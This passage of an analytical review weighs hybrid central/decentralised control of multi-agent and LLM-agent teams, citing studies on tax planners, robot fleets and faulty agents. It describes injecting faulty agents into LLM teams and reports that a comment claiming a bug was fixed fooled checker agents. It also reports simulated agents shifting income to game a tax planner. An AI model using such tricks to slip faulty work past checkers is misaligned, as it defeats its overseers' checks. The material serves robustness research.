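If the first two premises are true, each layer lacks something when it acts alone. The third makes combining the layers worthwhile. The fourth matters most for robustness, because a combined system could use all the available knowledge and still collapse when one layer makes a mistake.

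*Hierarchical Self-awareness and Authority for Scalable Self-integrating Systems*, by Diaconescu, Porter and colleagues, gives a more careful version of the first two premises. Any controller can process only limited information, so the higher levels of a large system see more of it, but in less detail, than the lower levels do. Every level therefore lacks knowledge that some decisions need.

That describes a large robot fleet well, but it fits language-model teams less well. An orchestrator can copy the principal's request into every brief using a few extra tokens, so the agents can be given the goal too. The centre may also misread the request and have the wrong goal itself. And agents can be wrong about their own situation, like the robots that misjudged their positions and the language models that couldn't predict which tasks they would fail.

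The third premise requires a rule for disagreements between the centre and the agents. Diaconescu and colleagues call this the question of authority, or whose decision has priority. A centre that always prevails may impose a plan that a local detail makes unworkable, but if the plan is only advice that agents can override, they may fail to coordinate. The paper's third option is a "yoyo" process, in which the centre sends down decisions and revises them when agents object. A dispatcher might send B to parcel Y, hear that ice on the ramp has made the trip much slower, and send A instead.

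A serious objection to hybrids is that each round of revision takes time and messages. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, the hybrid team took about six times as many turns as a single agent and succeeded no more often. Some hybrids avoid most of this back-and-forth by giving the centre a narrower job. Four such designs are common, and they protect against different problems.

### Fixed limits with free choice inside them

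In the simplest hybrid, the designer uses constraints, such as shields or rules of the road, to rule out joint outcomes the principal can't accept. Each agent then chooses freely among the allowed actions. This doesn't require the centre to know the local facts or the agents to know why the limits exist.

Enforced limits protect well against faulty or strategic agents but less well against a changing environment. Suppose a city has two bridges and the rules allow two robots on each at once. If one bridge closes, only two robots can cross at a time until somebody changes the rule, even if the other bridge could safely carry four.

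Diaconescu and colleagues connect this form to the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources. One of Ostrom's principles is that a community must have the right to organise itself. A higher authority can formally respect this right and still set limits so tight that the community has nothing left to decide. But if the authority only gives advice, communities may overuse a resource they share with others.

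### A planner that sets taxes

A centre can also set incentives and let the agents adapt to them. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained a planner to do this in a simulated economy. Four or ten agents gather and trade wood and stone, and build houses for coins. Some agents earn more per house than others. Each run has ten tax years of 100 steps. The planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each year, and all agents receive an equal share of the revenue.

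The planner can see trades but not the agents' skills. Each agent's reward rises with its after-tax income and falls with its effort. The planner's reward is a measure of social welfare, such as equality multiplied by productivity.

Training both layers together is unstable, because a new tax changes which behaviour benefits the agents most, and their response then changes which tax is best. Zheng and colleagues therefore staggered the training. The agents first learned without taxes and then with largely random ones, so they knew how to respond to many different rates before the planner started to optimise.

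In a simple economy with a single decision, the planner found almost the same taxes as the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which is optimal there. In the full simulation with four agents, its taxes raised equality times productivity by over 12% compared with Saez's formula, and average utility weighted towards poorer agents by over 8%. With ten agents, the gains were 8.6% and 2%.

The agents also exploited the boundary between the layers. The planner taxed annual income, but the agents controlled when they earned it, so high earners saved tax by moving income from one year to another. Suppose the rate is 60% on the first 100 coins in a year and 20% on the rest. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 120 in tax. If it earns nothing in the first year and 200 in the second, it pays only 80. The planner's taxes still produced the highest welfare, probably in part because it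 had trained against agents that behaved this way.

Later work weakened the case for the AI Economist. In *Oracles & Followers*, Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2022) point out that the method doesn't guarantee a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which a leader commits to the rule that works best for it, given that everyone else will respond as well as they can. After each change in taxes, Zheng and colleagues did not keep training the agents until their behavior settled, so the planner may have learned from responses that would not last. Parkes had also helped design the AI Economist.

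In *Large Legislative Models*, Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024) replaced everything the planner observes with constant values, and its performance stayed the same. The planner had apparently found one good tax schedule and didn't need to adjust it to events. In two of three other simulated environments, a much simpler program matched or beat the AI Economist. That program mostly repeats the best option it has found and occasionally tries another.

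These results suggest that a centre with a goal and a score for each attempt can set useful incentives without local facts, because the agents supply the local knowledge through their responses. That supports the third premise. But the results provide no evidence that hybrids adapt to a changing environment, because the planner does equally well without observations.

The test of strategic behaviour was also limited. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that all the agents shared one set of learned parameters, so no agent could discover a trick before its competitors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of tax systems depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on agents having no responses outside the model. In a real economy, for example, a high earner might move abroad. Zheng and colleagues compared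 the planner's taxes with other tax schedules and with no taxes, but not with a centre that assigns the jobs, so the results are little evidence of how a hybrid compares with top-down control.

### A centre that exists only during training

In centralised training with decentralised execution, the top-down and bottom-up layers operate at different times. For example, a designer might train a team of warehouse robots using a central program, then remove the program and let each robot act on its own observations.

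These robots choose their actions without a central controller, so they keep working if the network goes down. But that also means there is no controller to detect when the warehouse gets a new layout that their training didn't cover.

Li and colleagues tested three common methods of this kind on robot hands, drone swarms, traffic control and power grids. MADDPG coped better with disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO coped better with disturbed observations. The standard practice of giving all agents the same learned parameters could make a team less robust. Better training settings improved robustness by 35% and resilience by 60% on average. In half of the 18 tasks, these settings mattered more than the choice of method.

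The experiments show that robustness varies a great deal within this form of hybrid. They don't establish whether the form is more robust than the alternatives, because they didn't include a team under full central control or a team whose members trained separately.

### An observer that steps in when necessary

A centre can also leave a self-organising system alone except when it drifts. Researchers in organic computing, a field that grew out of a German research programme in the 2000s, call the usual design for this an observer/controller architecture. The agents coordinate by their own local rules. An observer collects measurements and condenses them into a few indicators, such as how evenly the agents are spread. If the indicators fall outside the range the designer considers acceptable, a controller changes something that influences the agents, such as a threshold or a price.

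Suppose 20 robots choose between two districts with equal numbers of parcels, and the observer counts them every few minutes. If each robot chooses at random, a split of 13 to 7 or worse occurs in about 26% of counts even though nothing is wrong. A split of 15 to 5 or worse occurs in about 4%. A controller that acts at 13 will often interfere for no reason, but one that waits for 15 will leave a lasting imbalance of 14 to 6 uncorrected. The observer also can't detect problems that its indicators don't measure. If the robots are evenly spread but all delivering to the wrong addresses, the count won't show it.

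This design uses little communication in normal times and should cope well if the centre fails, since the agents continue without it. Carlini played a role similar to the centre's with the 16 agents that wrote a compiler, letting them choose their own work until they all got stuck on the same bug.

Without a central observer, someone else has to watch for problems. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that decentralisation alone doesn't make any agent responsible for verifying results or recovering from failures. Its mechanism makes every agent that delegates work the local orchestrator of that work, much like the managers in Smith's Contract Net.

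### Fifteen settings between central and decentralised control

In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (October 2026), Peng, Lin and colleagues tried to measure what lies between the two extremes. They used the same language model and the same five agents throughout. Their "degree of freedom", d, runs from 0 to 1.

At d = 0, a central planner handles the whole request, choosing a worker for each step and reviewing the results. At d = 1, there is no planner, and whichever agent has the request can carry it out, split it or forward it. In between, a coordinator breaks the request into pieces and sends each at random to the central or the decentralised system. Up to d = 0.5, the pieces are small and the chance of going to the decentralised system is 2d. Above 0.5, they are larger and the chance is 2d − 1.

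The scale therefore has a jump in the middle. Every piece goes to the decentralised system at d = 0.5, but only about one in 5,000 does at d = 0.5001. A setting can be intermediate on this scale without mixing the two kinds of control.

In five of the six cases, an intermediate setting had a higher average accuracy than both ends. But Peng and colleagues warn that mixing may not be the cause, because only the intermediate settings break up the request. In one of the five cases, the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the most accurate setting used only the decentralised system.

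Grouping the fifteen settings by what they actually do makes the pattern clearer. Each figure below is the best average accuracy in its group.

| Test | Whole task, central | Pieces, almost all central | Pieces, mixed | Pieces, all or almost all decentralised | Whole task, decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 21.7% | 75.0% | 87.3% | 88.7% | 95.3% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 61.9% | 65.9% | 66.7% | 58.1% | 48.1% |
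| MMLU-Pro, agents with experience of BBH | 66.2% | 84.1% | 84.2% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| MMLU-Pro, agents with experience of MMLU-Pro | 70.5% | 84.8% | 84.8% | 83.9% | 64.3% |
| R-Bench-T (graduate-level questions) | 55.8% | 73.0% | 71.0% | 69.8% | 55.4% |
| SMFR (share trades by two investors) | 24.3% | 41.1% | 39.9% | 34.4% | 4.2% |

A real mixture wins outright only on AIME, by 0.8 percentage points, which is less than one of the 90 problems. It ties for first place in one of the MMLU-Pro rows. The comparison also gives mixtures an advantage, because the mixed column shows the best of nine settings, while the columns on either side each show the best of two. Breaking up the task made a much larger difference, raising the central system's accuracy on SMFR from 24.3% to 41.1%, for example.

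The study therefore gives little support to the third premise. It shows that a designer can mix the two systems without losing much accuracy, but not that mixing them helps. It also sent pieces to one system or the other at random, which is a poor test of the argument for hybrids, namely that each layer should make the decisions it has the knowledge to make.

Peng and colleagues measured accuracy under normal conditions, so their results are not direct evidence about robustness. The closest result is that accuracy varied more from run to run when the pieces were larger, with 1.1 to 4 times the variance found with small pieces. Larger pieces leave more choices to whichever system receives them, so a small early difference has more chances to change the result.

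### Teams with one faulty agent

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested robustness by making one agent in a team unreliable without telling the others. They either rewrote its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted errors into its messages. The experiments covered six existing systems, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and four tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, translating, and judging the quality of texts.

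| Structure | How messages travel | Average loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |
| Flat | Agents discuss as equals | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical | A mixture of one-way messages and discussion | 5.5% |

The hierarchical teams are the hybrids, so this result is the best experimental evidence for the claim that hybrids are the most robust. The ranking was the same with both models and both ways of introducing errors. The sizes of the losses are less certain, since the paper's conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical teams.

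Huang and colleagues attribute the result to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the answer. In one hierarchical system, the faulty agent was one of two debaters whose arguments went to a judge. In the linear systems, the faulty agent wrote the code, and no other agent had an alternative to compare with its work. The hierarchical teams therefore had more redundancy as well as a different structure, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Redundancy also explained much of why larger bidding teams coped better with missing agents in Minecraft.

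The fourth premise is that *each* layer catches the other's errors, and these results support only half of it. In the main experiments, the faulty agent was always one that did the work, never the judge. When the researchers instead made a task-giving agent faulty in one flat and one linear system, code quality fell further than when a worker was faulty. The linear system solved 22.0% of problems with a faulty product manager and 26.8% with a faulty programmer. In the flat system, the agent that received bad instructions had trouble recognising them because its role was to follow instructions.

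Two additions helped a great deal. The "Challenger" is an instruction for every agent to question the work it receives, and the "Inspector" is an extra agent that checks and corrects every message. In a three-agent coding team, a faulty programmer cut the success rate from 76.2% to 43.3%. The Challenger brought it back to 70.7%, the Inspector to 74.4% and both together to 75.0%. The Challenger is spread across the agents and the Inspector is central, so this is a small example of two layers doing slightly better together, although either one alone gave most of the benefit.

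Checks of this kind help mainly when an agent is faulty. In the same team without a faulty agent, the two checks left the success rate almost unchanged, at 76.8%. They would raise the average success rate by only about 0.3 percentage points if one run in 100 had such a fault, but by more than 6 if one run in five did. The Inspector has to read every message in either case, so a principal needs to know roughly how often agents fail before deciding whether a second layer is worth adding.

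### When both layers make the same mistake

The Inspector caught most of the errors even though it ran on the same kind of model as the agents it checked. But the researchers had inserted those errors, so the Inspector had no particular tendency to make them itself. A team's own mistakes are harder to catch if the worker and the checker misunderstand the same things.

Suppose a worker gets 10% of tasks wrong and a checker misses 10% of errors. If the misses are independent of the cause of the error, 1% of tasks end up wrong. Now suppose half of the worker's errors come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares. The checker misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, so 5.5% of tasks end up wrong. The checker still helps, but it leaves more than five times as many errors as a designer who assumed independence would expect.

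Huang and colleagues found an example of such a shared weakness. Agents accepted faulty code when it contained a comment that the bug had been fixed. This comment could mislead all six systems, including the hierarchical ones. Newer models may not be fooled by it, but a hybrid is still exposed to any weakness that both its layers share. An outside check, such as running the program, gives better protection than a supervisor built on the same model, as is also true in training when a judge scores a related model's work.

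*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how an invented fact or a wrong tool call can pass through several rounds of interaction in a tightly connected team until nobody can tell where it started. A hybrid design with frequent exchanges between its layers gives such errors more ways to spread.

### Organisations under shocks

The most relevant test of robustness to changes in the environment is a simulation in *Building resilient organizations* (Leitner, 2023). It uses Leitner's earlier model of top-down organisations, where a central designer has fixed the allocation of decisions, and bottom-up ones, where agents can trade decisions. In this simulation, agents can trade every 20 periods, and a shock after period 50 changes what each decision is worth.

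The table shows results for a severe shock when agents' rewards depended mostly on the rest of the group. The bottom-up agents traded according to how a decision affected their own reward. The best possible score is 1.

| Pattern of decisions | Organisation | Before the shock | Just after | Period 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate blocks | Top-down | 0.939 | 0.760 | 0.931 |
| Separate blocks | Bottom-up | 0.853 | 0.700 | 0.893 |
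| Connected throughout | Top-down | 0.737 | 0.665 | 0.716 |
| Connected throughout | Bottom-up | 0.714 | 0.649 | 0.709 |

The top-down organisations' scores fell further but were still higher at every point. They were less robust only if the principal cares about the size of the fall rather than the score that remains. A company that needs a score of at least 0.75 to survive would prefer the top-down design for separate blocks.

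Across all the conditions Leitner tested, bottom-up organisations returned to their earlier level in more cases. With separate blocks, the bottom-up organisation in the table ended 4.6% above its earlier level. Some of this may be ordinary learning, because the agents had had only two chances to trade decisions by period 50 and might have kept improving without a shock.

The simulation also gave the central designer an advantage: exact knowledge of which decisions affected one another. The shock changed the value of the decisions but not those connections, so the fixed allocation never went out of date. Leitner suggests changing the connections in future work, which would be a harder test for top-down design.

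These results fit the second premise, since agents that reacted to their own results could reorganise after the shock without instructions. They also count against the first premise in this setting, because a centre that knew the task's structure well gave its organisation a lasting advantage. Leitner didn't test a combination of the two, starting with the designer's allocation and letting agents trade after a shock. This might keep the advantages of both, but in Leitner's related study trading usually split up connected decisions, so trading might also destroy what made the central allocation good.

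### When almost every system is a hybrid

Both of Leitner's organisations already meet the definition of a hybrid. In the top-down version, a centre allocates the decisions but the agents make them. In the bottom-up version, the agents also trade decisions, but the centre sets their rewards. Anthropic's research system is also a hybrid, because its lead agent assigns subtasks and the subagents choose their own searches.

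Researchers also apply the idea of a hybrid to very different designs, so a result for one is weak evidence about the others. In Kim and colleagues' hybrid, subagents under an orchestrator can message one another. Peng and colleagues mix two control systems at random. Paine and colleagues describe their robot boats as combining top-down and bottom-up methods, but the boats have no central controller. Each boat keeps a numerical opinion about which team to join, adjusts it in response to its neighbours' opinions, and then plans its own movements.

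If nearly every working system is a hybrid, the most robust system is almost certainly a hybrid, and so is the most fragile. The claim that hybrids are the most robust is useful only if it includes which decision the centre makes and which disturbance that is meant to withstand. For example, Huang and colleagues' results support having one agent compare several independent attempts in case a worker is faulty. This would not help if every worker had used the same false map.
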